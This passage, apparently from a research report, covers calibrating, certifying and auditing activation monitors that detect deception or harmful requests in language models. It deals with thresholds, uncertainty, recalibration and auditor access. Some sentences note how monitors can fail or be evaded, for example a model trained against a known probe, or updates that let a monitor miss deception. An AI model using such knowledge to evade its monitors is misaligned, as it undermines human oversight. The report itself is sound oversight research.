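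2. Fix the reading point. The auditor writes down the model version, numeric precision, chat template, layer, tokens and rule for combining token scores.
3. Run the reference items through the model and record their scores.
4. Set the threshold on harmless traffic from the intended use, so that a chosen share of it, say 1%, exceeds the threshold.
5. Freeze the monitor and measure its error rates on held-out data, which played no part in training the monitor or setting the threshold.
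6. Issue a certificate with the error rates, their uncertainty, the conditions under which they hold and the events that end its validity.

The certificate should give error rates instead of the probability that an answer is a lie, because that probability depends on how common lies are. Suppose the reference set has 500 lies and 500 honest answers, and that 30 of the lies and 10 of the honest answers score between 1.0 and 1.5. Within the set, 75% of the answers in that band are lies. If only one answer in 1,000 is a lie in deployment, the probability that an answer in that band is a lie falls to 3/(3 + 999), or 0.3%, since lies are three times as likely as honest answers to score there.

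### Two thresholds that went wrong

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research reported that their deception probe caught at least 96% of deceptive answers at a false-positive rate of 1%. Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this figure only by following the released code, which appears to differ from the published method. The probe scores an answer by averaging over its tokens, but the code set the threshold at the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the harmless calibration answers. When Cooney and colleagues set the threshold using whole-answer scores instead, detection on the role-playing dataset fell to 73.2%.

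The faulty threshold was too low, possibly because the answers differed in length. Suppose 95 of 100 harmless answers have 400 tokens each, none scoring above 1, and the other five have 20 tokens each, all scoring 3. Only 100 of the 38,100 tokens score 3, so the 99th percentile of token scores is at most 1. A threshold of 1 flags all five short answers, a false-positive rate of 5% instead of 1%. It also flags lies with an average score of 2, which a correct threshold would miss. AUROC would not reveal the mistake because it does not depend on the threshold.

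Alpman and Altun show that a correctly calculated threshold can produce too many false alarms when the harmless text used to set it differs from the text being monitored. They set a threshold for 5% false alarms on harmless prompts from xTRam1, a prompt-injection dataset, then applied it to the safe prompts in XSTest, which sound alarming. Transferred probes raised false alarms on 31% of the XSTest prompts and native probes on 27%, so most of the error came from the choice of text and little from the change of model.

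Alpman and Altun then used half of XSTest's 250 safe prompts to set the threshold and the other half to check it. They repeated this with 100 random splits. The false-alarm rate was about 5%, as intended. At that rate, the transferred probes caught 81.1% of unsafe prompts, close to the native probes' 86.0%.

As Alpman and Altun point out, any scoring rule would have come close to 5% in this test, even a useless one. If the calibration prompts and a new prompt come at random from the same pool, the new prompt is equally likely to take any place in the ranking. With n calibration prompts and a threshold at the k-th highest score, the expected false-alarm rate is therefore

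k / (n + 1).

With 125 calibration prompts and the threshold set at the sixth-highest score, the false-alarm rate averages 6/126, or 4.8%, across possible calibration sets. The true rate varies between sets of 125 with a standard deviation of 1.9 percentage points, compared with 0.2 points for sets of 10,000 and a 5% target. A correct false-alarm rate does not show how good a monitor is, so auditors should compare monitors by their recall at that rate.

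Real traffic has no labels, but this matters little if the behavior being monitored is rare. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, treating all the traffic as harmless changes the measured false-alarm rate by at most 0.01 percentage points. This approximation fails if the behavior is common. If 2% of answers are deceptive and the auditor sets the threshold so that only 1% of all answers exceed it, the monitor must miss at least half of the deceptive ones. Since nobody knows how often deployed models deceive, someone would have to read a sample of the highest-scoring answers before trusting the threshold.

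### Three alarms in 300 prompts

Suppose the auditor tests the frozen monitor on 300 held-out harmless prompts and it raises three alarms. The measured false-positive rate is 1%, but the true rate could plausibly be a third of that or almost three times as high. The exact binomial method, also called Clopper–Pearson, finds the two rates at which the result would just become surprising:

- the lower limit is the rate at which three or more alarms would occur 2.5% of the time;
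- the upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time.

| Result | Measured rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 alarms in 300 harmless prompts | 0% | 0% to 1.2% |
| 3 alarms in 300 | 1% | 0.2% to 2.9% |
| 30 alarms in 3,000 | 1% | 0.7% to 1.4% |
| 100 alarms in 10,000 | 1% | 0.8% to 1.2% |
| 40 of 50 lies caught | 80% | 66% to 90% |

An auditor can usually gather 10,000 harmless prompts but far fewer verified lies, so the uncertainty in recall will often be much larger than the uncertainty in the false-positive rate.

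Laboratories usually write a result as y ± U, where U is the expanded uncertainty. For three alarms in 300, the usual approximation gives 1% ± 1.1%, which includes impossible negative rates. The *ILAC P14 Supplemental Checklist* (2012) from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) requires accredited laboratories to report the value, the uncertainty and the coverage probability, but notes that asymmetrical uncertainties may need a different format. A certificate should also name the method used to calculate the interval, since the Wilson method, also common, gives 0.3% to 2.9% for the same data.

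All these intervals assume the cases are independent. If the 10,000 prompts come from 500 conversations of 20 prompts each, and alarms within a conversation have a correlation of 0.2, the variance grows by a factor of 1 + 19 × 0.2 = 4.8. The test is then only as precise as one with about 2,080 independent prompts, and the interval widens to roughly 0.6% to 1.5%.

Published research also understates uncertainty when it treats related tests as independent. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* reports a large drop in AUROC in 43.3% of tests after one kind of fine-tuning, with an interval of 39.8% to 47.0%. That interval treats 720 tests as independent, but they involve only two models and four monitoring tasks, and each group of five probes was trained on overlapping data, so the real uncertainty must be larger. Alpman and Altun were more careful. Their 30 pairs of models came from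 the same six models, so they resampled whole models when computing their main intervals.

### The rest of the uncertainty budget

An uncertainty budget lists everything that could have changed a result and estimates the size of each effect. For an activation monitor, the number of test cases is only one item on that list.

| Source of uncertainty | Evidence of its size | How an auditor could estimate it |
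|---|---|---|
| Labels | Roughly a third of one set of test questions may have wrong or ambiguous answers | Have other people relabel a sample |
| Random seed | Standard errors from 0.002 to 0.126 AUROC over three runs | Train the probe many times |
| Layer | Reading three layers earlier cost some transferred probes about 0.1 AUROC | Test neighbouring layers |
| Prompt format and wording | Rewording one question cost up to 0.14 balanced accuracy | Test several wordings |
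| Distribution shift | False alarms rose from 5% to 31% | Test each kind of traffic separately |

The first row concerns WMDP, a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge that part of Liars' Bench is based on. Cooney and colleagues had a model check the questions. It flagged 20% for a wrong official answer, 8% for ambiguity or several correct answers, and 2% for having no correct answer. Manual spot checks found a similarly high error rate.

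Even a few wrong labels can distort a low false-positive rate. If a share e of the "harmless" test cases is really harmful, a monitor with recall r and true false-positive rate p will appear to have a false-positive rate of

(1 − e)p + er.

With e = 2%, r = 80% and p = 1%, the measured rate is 2.6%, more than twice the true rate. Collecting more cases doesn't help, because the same share of them will be mislabelled. The formula assumes that the monitor catches mislabelled cases as often as other harmful ones. Borderline cases are probably harder both to label and to catch, which would make the error smaller.

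The effect of the random seed varies greatly between tasks. When Bakker and Louizos repeated their experiments with three seeds, the standard error of the AUROC was 0.002 for native anchored probes on BeaverTails, 0.046 for transferred probes, and 0.126 for those transferred to GPT-OSS. In the Gemini study, Kramár and colleagues found that seeds mattered less than design. Picking the best of 100 seeds on validation data typically lowered the weighted test error by 0.3 percentage points, while the best design beat the simplest by 3.9 points.

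Wording can matter as much as the choice of model. When Cooney and colleagues changed the Did-You-Lie probe's question to ask whether the model had been honest, median balanced accuracy across their models fell only from 0.82 to 0.79, but balanced accuracy on DeepSeek-V3.2 fell from 0.87 to 0.73. Changing a probe's training text can even reverse which of two models scores higher. The Apollo probe scored 0.95 on Qwen 3.5 27B and 0.84 on Qwen 3.6 27B with its original training pairs, but 0.82 and 0.92 with a more varied set. An auditor who used only one of these sets could reach the wrong conclusion about which model's lies are easier to detect.

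If the effects are independent, the auditor can combine them as a laboratory does. When a monitor catches 40 of 50 lies, the standard uncertainty from sampling is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 50), or 5.7 percentage points. Suppose repeated training adds 3 points and rewording adds 4. The combined uncertainty is

√(5.7² + 3² + 4²) = 7.6 points.

Doubling the combined standard uncertainty covers about 95% of cases, so the monitor's recall is 80% ± 15 points. This range doesn't include the effect of distribution shift, because nobody can estimate a standard deviation for traffic they haven't seen. The certificate's scope would address distribution shift by naming the kinds of traffic the auditor tested.

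### What the certificate would say

A regulator also has to decide how uncertainty affects whether a monitor passes. Suppose the limit is 2% false alarms. A monitor with three false alarms in 300 passes if the rule uses only the measured rate, but fails if the whole interval must lie below the limit, because the interval extends to 2.9%. A monitor with 100 false alarms in 10,000 passes under both rules. UKAS's *LAB 5 Reporting Calibration Results* (2021), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation service, requires a certificate to describe the decision rule unless the quoted specification already implies it.

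Expiry dates on calibration certificates are less common than they might seem. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for calibration laboratories, a certificate may recommend a recalibration interval only if the customer has agreed to it. Laws or regulations may override this, according to a summary of the standard by NIST (2018). An AI regulator could therefore require an expiry date, and would have good reason to, since a vendor has little interest in asking for one. The certificate should also lapse when the vendor changes anything listed under the reading point, because a vendor can change its model the day after the auditor signs the certificate.

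### Where the traceability chain breaks

A certificate from one auditor is comparable with another's only if both lead back to the same reference. By analogy with weights, the chain for an activation monitor would be

reference set → auditor's master monitor → monitor on the vendor's model → result for a new answer.

| Link | For a shop scale | For an activation monitor | Where it can break |
|---|---|---|---|
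| Reference | The definition of the kilogram | Answers with certified labels | Nobody can certify what a model believed |
| First calibration | National standard to local standard | Reference set to master monitor | The result holds only for the auditor's own model |
| Second calibration | Local standard to working weights | Master monitor to vendor's monitor | The two monitors read different models |
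| Use | Working weights to shop scale | Vendor's monitor to real traffic | Real lies may differ from reference lies |

After the reference itself, the most serious break in the chain of calibrations is at the second calibration. An inspector can test two scales with the same weight, but the same false answer may be a lie when one model gives it and not when another does.

The chain works better for properties of the prompt. If the monitors detect requests for help with a cyberattack, for example, the auditor can run the master monitor and the vendor's monitor on the same 1,000 labelled prompts and compare the results. Under a note in JCGM's *metrological traceability* entry, a comparison between two measurement standards counts as a calibration if it is used to check and, where necessary, correct the value assigned to one of them.

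For deception, someone has to get the vendor's model to lie and then label its answers afresh. The written procedure for producing and labelling lies replaces the master monitor as the reference. JCGM allows a measurement procedure to serve as a reference, so this is legitimate traceability, but it is weak here because a prompt that makes one model lie may not work on another.

The entry also lists what the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) looks for when it confirms traceability. An AI auditor could already provide some of these items, namely a documented procedure, a documented uncertainty and a calibration interval. Others are still missing, including a national or international standard at the end of the chain of calibrations.

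### What should trigger recalibration

| Change | Suggested response | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, including small add-on adapters | Repeat steps 3 to 6 | AUROC fell below 0.70 in about one test in seven |
| Quantisation | Spot check | None of 840 tests fell below 0.70, but a few showed large drops |
| New chat template or standard instructions | Repeat steps 3 to 6 | A shorter prompt format cost native probes about 0.1 AUROC |
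| New product or group of users | Set and check a new threshold | The wrong harmless text gave 31% false alarms instead of 5% |
| New monitoring code | Repeat steps 4 to 6 | Correcting a threshold cut detection from 96% to 73.2% |

The first two rows come from *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, which recommends rechecking monitors after any change to a model's weights. Merging the fine-tuned changes into the main weights gave almost the same results as running them as a separate adapter. Fine-tuning did the most damage when the base model was already quantised.

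AUROC understates the damage at the low false-positive rates that monitors need. Across all the updates, harmfulness probes lost a median of 0.024 AUROC, but their recall at a 1% false-positive rate fell by 10 percentage points. In a small test of 12 cases, probes that read the model's response lost more AUROC than probes that read the prompt (0.082 against 0.030). This is a concern for deception monitors because they have to read responses.

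In the study, realignment without labels counted as a successful repair if it recovered half of the lost AUROC or brought AUROC back above 0.70. Most repairs did much better than that, and privacy probes returned almost exactly to their original AUROC. The auditor would still need to set and check the monitor's threshold again. Realignment also requires activations from both versions of the model on the same texts, so the vendor would have to keep the old version or its recorded activations.

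A large company may have hundreds of monitors to recheck. For the study, Duan trained a predictor to identify which ones would fail, using only information available before the update. When only 30% could be rechecked, the predictor's ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the failures than a simple table of past averages. The predictor was barely better than the table for a language model absent from its training data, so it can help companies decide which monitors to recheck first but can't replace testing them.

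Training can also change a model so that a monitor misses its target, which is a reason to repeat the tests on reference items that the developer has never seen.

Laboratories don't rely on recalibration dates alone. OIML's *Revision of D 10* (2022), part of the work to replace ILAC and OIML's *Guidelines for the determination of calibration intervals of measuring instruments* (2007), adds a note on maintaining traceability that lists recalibration at set intervals, process control and intermediate checks.

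Checking a monitor between calibrations should be easier than checking a scale. A vendor could run the same 100 texts through the model every day and compare the scores with those on the certificate. If the weights, template and code haven't changed, the scores should match apart from small rounding differences, and a larger difference would reveal an undeclared change. This check would not detect a change in the traffic, so the vendor should also watch the number of alarms. A monitor with a 1% false-positive rate should raise about 100 false alarms on 10,000 independent harmless requests, normally between 80 and 120. If it raises 150, someone should read the flagged requests to find out whether misuse has increased or the threshold no longer suits the traffic.

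## Whether different laboratories would get the same result

A regulator that accepts certificates from several auditors needs to know whether another laboratory would get the same scores as the vendor, as well as whether the vendor's monitor gives the same scores over time. Rerunning the same 100 texts every day tests only the second.

The first concerns repeatability and the second concerns reproducibility. JCGM's *repeatability condition of measurement* also requires that measurements be repeated in the same place over a short period. Even the procedure may differ under reproducibility conditions, so JCGM advises stating which conditions changed and which did not.

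Good repeatability within one laboratory is not evidence of good reproducibility across laboratories. Suppose repeated results within one laboratory have a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points, while the laboratories' long-run averages have a standard deviation of 2 points. Single results from different laboratories then have a standard deviation of √(0.3² + 2²), or 2.02 points. A laboratory that only repeats its own test can measure the 0.3-point variation but not the differences between laboratories, which account for almost all of the total.

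### How proficiency tests score a laboratory

An interlaboratory comparison can reveal these differences. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the comparison is a proficiency test when the organiser judges participants against criteria set in advance, according to *Proficiency testing*, an entry from the EU's railway agency (ERA). Another standard, ISO/IEC 17043, covers the organisers' competence and impartiality. Regulators are among those who can use that standard to decide which organisers to recognise (IEC, 2023).

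The organiser needs an assigned value, which is the best available estimate of the right answer. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Chemical Proficiency Testing Statistical Manual* (2024), which Australia's National Measurement Institute follows, allows four ways to get one. The organiser can average the participants' results, pay a reference laboratory to measure it, use a certified material, or add a known amount of a substance to a clean sample. An average requires at least six results and is not traceable to anything outside the group.

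In one Australian test, 21 laboratories measured the strength of a methamphetamine sample. Eighteen reported between 54.3% and 61%, and the other three reported 45.9%, 71.2% and 100%. The assigned value was 57.4% ± 1.4%, calculated as a robust average, which gives outliers little weight.

Organisers commonly use two scores. If x is the laboratory's result and X the assigned value,

z = (x − X) / σ and E_n = (x − X) / √(U_x² + U_X²).

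The σ in the z-score is the spread the organiser considers reasonable, not the spread of the actual results. A z-score of up to 2 in either direction is acceptable, and one of 3 or more is not. If σ is 3 points in the methamphetamine test, the laboratory that reported 61% gets a z-score of 1.2 and the one that reported 71.2% gets 4.6.

E_n uses the expanded uncertainties of the two values, U_x and U_X, and a result is acceptable if E_n is between −1 and 1. If the laboratory that reported 71.2% had stated an uncertainty of ±2 points, its E_n would be 5.7. With ±15 points, it would pass with an E_n of 0.92. E_n therefore tests whether a laboratory's stated uncertainty is large enough to account for its error, so a laboratory can pass with a result too uncertain to be useful. The Australian institute calculates both scores.

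A third score, zeta, has the same form as E_n but uses standard uncertainties instead of expanded ones, and its limit is 2, as Eurachem's *Understanding PT performance assessment* explains. An expanded uncertainty is usually twice the standard one, so the two scores normally lead to the same verdict. Using one kind of uncertainty in the other's formula makes the score wrong by a factor of two.

National metrology institutes test one another in key comparisons, such as the kilogram comparison of 2025, under a 1999 mutual recognition arrangement. Henson and Guliyeva, in *Review of the implementation and operation of the CIPM MRA*, count over 1,700 registered comparisons, which support the work of some 70,000 accredited laboratories. According to BIPM, the organisers decide in exceptional cases that no reference value is appropriate, and then report only how well each pair of institutes agrees.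 An AI comparison could do the same for deception, where nobody can supply a certified right answer.

### Three institutes test the same model

The nearest precedent in AI is a pilot that the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) ran between October and November 2024. The US, UK and Singapore institutes tested Meta's open model Llama-3.1 405B on public benchmarks. All three institutes ran GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and SQuAD2.0, a reading test that includes unanswerable questions. Only the US institute ran the third benchmark, MMMLU, which covers 14 languages.

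| Institute | GSM8K, correct answers (%) | SQuAD2.0, F1 score (%) | Prompt for SQuAD2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 89.9, later 96.2 | 77.5 | Four examples, basic instructions |
| UK | 94.8 ± 0.6 | 73.3 ± 0.4 | No examples, basic instructions |
| US | 96.4 ± 0.5 | 82.7 ± 0.3 | No examples, detailed instructions, written reasoning |

On GSM8K, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason in writing. Singapore and the US used the same eight examples, but their first results still differed by 6.5 points. The teams shared their code and read the transcripts together. They traced the differences to the limit on the length of the model's reasoning and to parsing, the step in which a program extracts the final answer from the response. A short limit can cut the model off before it reaches an answer, and a parser written to look for "1200" may mark "$1,200"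 wrong.

Singapore could have repeated its test many times and kept getting about 89.9%, because its code would have treated the answers the same way each time. Only comparing its result with the other institutes' revealed the problem. But the corrected 96.2% is weaker evidence of agreement than it looks, because the team already knew the other results when it looked for the fault. In a proficiency test, participants submit their results before seeing anyone else's.

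The SQuAD2.0 results, by contrast, differ because the institutes deliberately wrote different prompts to see how much the prompts mattered. The gap between the UK and the US was 9.4 points. One institute measured how well the model does with basic instructions and the other how well it does with careful prompting, so neither made a mistake. The renamed International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recognises in its later guidance that the choice between them depends on the purpose of the test.

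### What "±" has to mean

The institutes did not say what the "±" in their results means. Their GSM8K results differ by 1.6 points, and whether the UK and US clearly disagree depends on that meaning, because E_n is the difference divided by the combined expanded uncertainty.

| If "±" is | Expanded uncertainties | Combined | E_n |
|---|---|---|---|
| an expanded uncertainty | 0.6 and 0.5 | 0.78 | 2.05 |
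| a standard error | 1.2 and 1.0 | 1.56 | 1.02 |

On the first reading, the two institutes disagree by twice the permitted amount. On the second, their disagreement is at the limit, but because the published figures are rounded, E_n could be anywhere from about 0.9 to 1.2.

The second reading is probably right, because the standard errors calculated from GSM8K's 1,319 test questions match the published figures. The standard error is √(0.948 × 0.052 / 1,319), or 0.6 percentage points, for a score of 94.8%, and 0.5 points for 96.4%. Readers shouldn't have to work this out themselves, and they couldn't if a result combined several sources of uncertainty.

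The formula also assumes that the two errors are independent, but the institutes used the same questions. If the set happened to be easy, both scores would be too high, and the shared error would cancel out of the difference. A better method compares the results question by question. The gap of 1.6 points is about 21 questions. If the errors were independent, the US run would be the only correct one on about 66 questions and the UK run on about 45, which gives an E_n of about 1. Suppose the numbers were 31 and 10 instead. The gap is still 21 questions, but its standard error falls to √(31 + 10), or 6.4 questions, and E_n rises to 1.6. Accounting for the shared questions can therefore turn a borderline result into a clear disagreement, but the organiser needs every laboratory's answer to every question to do this.

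Neither calculation includes error caused by software, which mattered most. A standard error based on the number of questions measures the chance variation from which questions were in the set. Singapore's first result was off by about six points because of its software, but an uncertainty calculated this way would have been less than one point.

### What the later exercises added

The network's second exercise tested two open models in ten languages. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that Singapore ran the tests in every language. Japan and Australia then independently ran the Japanese and Mandarin tests with the same settings but slightly different computing environments, to see how much this difference affected the results. To check repeatability, Singapore ran the English tests three times and the Japanese tests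 twice, and considered the runs consistent enough to base the published results on one run per language.

This exercise also illustrates how laboratories can agree and still be wrong. A language model graded the responses, and human annotators then checked its verdicts. The annotators judged 81 of one model's 400 Japanese responses unacceptable, and the grader had accepted 40 of those 81. For the other model, it had accepted 19 of the 30 responses they judged unacceptable. If several institutes had relied on that grader alone, their results would have agreed closely, but they would all have missed about half or more of the unacceptable responses. The annotators could see the grader's verdicts while they worked, so the true disagreement may be larger. The Japanese team recommended hiding the verdicts in future.

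The International Network of AI Safety Institutes agreed on all prompts for the cybersecurity part of the exercise before testing began, which shortened the review afterwards, according to its *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025).

The third exercise covered agents. In its cybersecurity part, the UK, the EU AI Office and Australia began with identical settings on two open models, then each varied something different, such as the tools available to the agent. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses a statistical model to estimate the effect of each change, with 95% intervals. The choice of benchmark had the largest effect. Removing one tool or rewording the agent's instructions had no significant effect.

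Agents had poor repeatability on individual tasks. Two models attempted each of 79 tasks ten times under fixed settings. One both succeeded and failed on 45 tasks, and the other on 39. Two laboratories that each attempted every task once could therefore disagree about many tasks without either making an error. The uncertainty in the overall success rate did not shrink noticeably after five attempts per task.

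The published accounts disagree on one finding. Seah and colleagues write that higher temperature, a setting that makes a model's word choices more random, reduced Model E's success and left Model F unaffected. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, a summary of the same work, reports that it reduced Model F's success and left Model E unaffected. The full report by Seah and colleagues is more likely to be right, because it also explains why temperature had no effect on Model F: other settings restricted that model to its more probable words at any temperature. Using the same temperature therefore did not create the same conditions for both models, and a comparison that fixes only the settings people usually mention may let others vary.

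Network members have since agreed that others should be able to repeat an evaluation and that uncertainty estimates are critical, according to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*.

### A comparison for activation monitors

All three exercises scored what models wrote or did. No group of laboratories appears to have run a similar comparison on activation monitors, but the method would transfer easily, and checking that every laboratory receives the same material would be simpler than in chemistry. Before Australia's chemists send out samples, they pick at least seven packages at random, preferably ten, and usually test each twice to check that the batch is uniform. Laboratories comparing monitors would share files, and could confirm that the copies are identical with a checksum, a short code calculated from a file's contents.

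In the design proposed here, an organiser would send at least six laboratories the same open-weight model and 3,000 finished transcripts, 500 of which have the property to be detected. The laboratories would run the model over these transcripts without generating new text, which removes the randomness that affected the agent tests. A request for help with a cyberattack would be a sensible first thing to detect, because experts can label such requests. Each laboratory would register its method in advance, run the full test twice on different days and submit its results before seeing anyone else's.

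| | Round 1 | Round 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Model and transcripts | Supplied | Supplied |
| Probe and threshold | Supplied | Each laboratory makes its own |
| Laboratory returns | A score for every transcript | An alarm or no alarm for every transcript, and error rates with uncertainties |
| New source of differences | Software, hardware, and handling of templates, layers and tokens | Training texts, labels, probe design and threshold |

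Round 1 tests only whether a laboratory can run a model and read its activations correctly. The organiser made the probe, so its scores can serve as assigned values once a second team has checked them. Scores should differ very little between laboratories. Suppose rounding shifts scores by up to 0.01, and 12 of the 3,000 transcripts score within 0.01 of the threshold. Two laboratories could then disagree on up to 12 alarms without either making a mistake. A laboratory that differs on 60 has probably used the wrong chat template or layer. It is easy to pick the wrong layer because some software counts the model's input as layer 0 and some doesn't. The organiser could also supply recorded activations for a few transcripts. If a laboratory gets the right scores from those but the wrong ones from its own activations, the fault is in how it runs the model.

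If the laboratories worked from written instructions alone, even a round that seems this easy would catch mismatches like the one between Apollo Research's published method and its code.

Round 2 measures how much the result depends on who builds the monitor. Each laboratory would receive a written definition of the property, train its own probe on its own texts and aim for 1% false alarms. Laboratories that passed round 1 can run the model properly, so large differences in round 2 would come mainly from the monitors. The organiser should compare alarms on individual transcripts as well as error rates, because two laboratories that each catch 400 of the 500 harmful transcripts may have all 400 in common or as few as 300.

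If the results of round 2 vary widely, the organiser could repeat it with the same training texts for every laboratory. If the laboratories then got similar results, their choice of texts would explain the earlier differences. For deception, this is the most likely outcome, because the wording of the training instructions accounted for most of the variation in results among Natarajan and colleagues' probes.

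The monitors could agree in round 2 and still not work. If every laboratory trained its deception probe on instructed lies, all the probes might flag the same transcripts and miss the same trained lies, much as the shared grader missed the same unacceptable responses. The transcripts for a deception round should include some from models with a hidden behaviour that people have confirmed by observation.

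### From open models to closed ones

Passing both rounds would show that a laboratory can do the work on one open model. On a closed model, the laboratories would lose much of their independence. A vendor is unlikely to send its weights to six laboratories, so they would all have to use the vendor's own installation. If the vendor's software returned activations from the wrong layer, every laboratory would compute the same wrong scores and E_n would be close to zero. In JCGM's terms, the laboratories would be different operators using mostly the same measuring system.

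The vendor might also update the model between visits. In comparisons of radiometric quantities, such as a lamp's brightness, participating laboratories often measure before and after the coordinating laboratory does. Auditors could similarly run the vendor's daily check at the start and end of every visit.

Laboratories that agree on one model may not agree on another, since the Apollo probe's accuracy differed clearly even between two versions of Qwen. Their probes may all work on an easy model but give very different results on a harder one.

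Vendors could close part of the gap by joining round 1 and running the open model and supplied probe in the software they use to monitor their own products. A pass would be good evidence that the software reads activations correctly, at least for that model. The remaining test would be to give two auditors separate access to the same frozen version of a closed model, have each build and certify a monitor, and compare their certificates transcript by transcript.

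## What access auditors need and who can require it

Two auditors can compare monitors on a closed model only if its developer lets them read the model's activations. How much more access they need depends on the task, but most monitoring tasks require far less than a copy of the model.

### Matching access to the task

An activation of 4,096 numbers, stored at two bytes each, takes about 8 kilobytes. Recording one layer's activations for a million tokens therefore produces about 8 gigabytes. For many tasks, the auditor needs only one activation per text.

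| Task | Least access needed | Data involved |
|---|---|---|
| Fit another model's probe to this one | One activation for each of 600 unlabelled anchor texts | 5 megabytes per layer |
| Train a native probe | One activation for each of 3,000 texts that the auditor has labelled | 25 megabytes per layer |
| Measure the error rates of the vendor's own monitor | The monitor's score for each of the auditor's 3,000 texts | 6 kilobytes |
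| Watch real traffic | Live scores from a monitor that the vendor runs, and a sample of flagged texts | 2 bytes per score, plus the texts |
| Suppress a model's awareness of being tested | An interface for changing activations while the model runs | Nothing has to leave the vendor |
| Plant a hidden behaviour to test a monitor | Permission to fine-tune a copy of the model | Nothing has to leave the vendor |
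| Examine any part of the model without the vendor's help | Full weights | 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion parameters |

These are minimums, and a transferred probe still needs checking on labelled texts. A monitor that reads windows of tokens needs every token's activation, and storing these for 3,000 transcripts of 2,000 tokens each would take 49 gigabytes per layer.

For real traffic, it is easier to send the probe to the vendor than to send the activations to the auditor. A linear probe's weights take up 8 kilobytes, the same as one token's activation at one layer, while a service that handles a billion tokens a day would produce 8 terabytes of activations per layer each day. But a vendor that has the probe can train its model against it, so an auditor who wants to keep the probe secret has to copy the activations out or run the probe where the vendor can't see it.

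### Two scales from January 2026

Two papers published in the same month propose scales for outside access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) classifies access to the model itself as black-box, grey-box or white-box. Black-box evaluators see only outputs, sometimes including the model's written reasoning. Grey-box evaluators also get limited access to the internals, and white-box evaluators can read and change activations and fine-tune the model however they like. The paper defines three access levels, AL1 to AL3, by combining these categories with the information about the model and the working time that evaluators get.

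The levels don't suit activation monitors well. The paper lists observing activations as a grey-box method, but AL2, its grey-box level, includes fine-tuning and log-probabilities and omits activations. Activations first appear at AL3, together with gradients and the ability to change the model's internal state, neither of which a probe needs. A company could therefore grant everything in AL2 and still refuse to run 600 anchor texts. The paper describes its list of methods as a menu, so a company could also offer read-only activations separately. Charnock and colleagues knew of no outside evaluator who had tried white-box access on a closed model.

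*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) grades audits by how much confidence they justify. Its four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) cover the whole company, including its records, staff and computing hardware.

| Level | Access to the model | Length | Rough cost | What the auditor takes on trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Outputs, written reasoning and logits (raw scores for each possible next token) | Weeks to a few months | $300,000 to $600,000 | Most of what the company says |
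| AAL-2, moderate | Grey-box | Months | $1 million or more | That the company is not actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3, high | White-box, for all models | Several years | Several million dollars a year | That the monitoring equipment works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4, very high | Weights, training data and hardware | Continuous | Several million dollars a year | That nobody has found an entirely new way to cheat |

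Brundage and colleagues call the cost estimates very uncertain. They recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. They considered AAL-3 possible by early 2027 and AAL-4 by late 2027, if companies and governments invested heavily.

AAL-2 is the lowest level at which an auditor could use activation monitors. According to the paper, auditors at that level would use a model's internals to look for sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance. But an AAL-2 auditor assumes the company is honest. A regulator that wanted the readings because it doubted a company's honesty would need either AAL-3 or a separate way to check the activations.

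### What could leak

Companies worry that access to internals would reveal how they built their models. The worry is reasonable, as the last step of a language model shows. The model multiplies its final activation h, a list of d numbers, by a matrix U that has one row for each token in the vocabulary:

logits = Uh.

Suppose d is 2, the vocabulary has three tokens, and the rows of U are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 3) gives logits of 2, 3 and 5, and (4, −1) gives 4, −1 and 3. The third logit is always the sum of the first two, so someone who sees only logits can work out that each activation contains two numbers. Charnock and colleagues cite research that used log-probabilities in a similar way to find how many numbers a model's activations contain.

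Someone who sees the activations as well as the logits can solve for U itself. In this example, two activations and their logits are enough. If each activation has 4,096 numbers, it takes 4,096 independent activations, which the model could produce from about 3,000 words of text. U is only a small part of a large model, but Charnock and colleagues warn that access to activations and gradients could help an attacker recover other parameters.

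An anchor pass reveals much less. Activations from one middle layer, supplied without logits, don't allow this calculation, and 600 of them can't span 4,096 dimensions anyway, though they do reveal the model's width. Activations from real conversations are more sensitive, because tools such as Anthropic's verbaliser can recover the subject of a text from them. Auditors should protect them as carefully as the conversations themselves.

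An honest auditor could still cause a leak. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) ranks threats by the resources an attacker needs and by how deliberate the act has to be, from someone accidentally posting an access key online to a government stealing the weights. Auditors who work for several companies might also unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another. This is a particular problem for a common monitor, which is most useful if the same people see every company's activations.

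Access also takes staff time, since companies need people to set up the safeguards and supervise the visitors. A long evaluation can delay a release. The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI asks companies to allow at least 20 business days for most evaluations, while outside evaluators of Claude Sonnet 4.5 got about a week.

### Keeping the weights in place

Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site evaluations because the company keeps full control of the weights. They think countries would resist compulsory inspections by foreigners unless there were an international body like the one for nuclear energy, but companies can invite auditors. The auditor brings the texts, runs them on the company's machines and leaves with error rates. Brundage and colleagues point to corporate mergers, in which small "clean teams" study a rival's confidential data in isolated rooms and stay out of decisions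 where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest.

A remote interface can offer similar protection. The auditor sends a text and a layer number, and the company's server returns an activation without releasing the weights. The company can block requests for other layers, cap the number of requests and keep a log. Tlaie and Farrell call a broader version "de facto white-box" access, in which the evaluator can run any analysis on the model without copying its parameters. They cite the National Deep Inference Fabric as evidence that researchers can already study large models this way.

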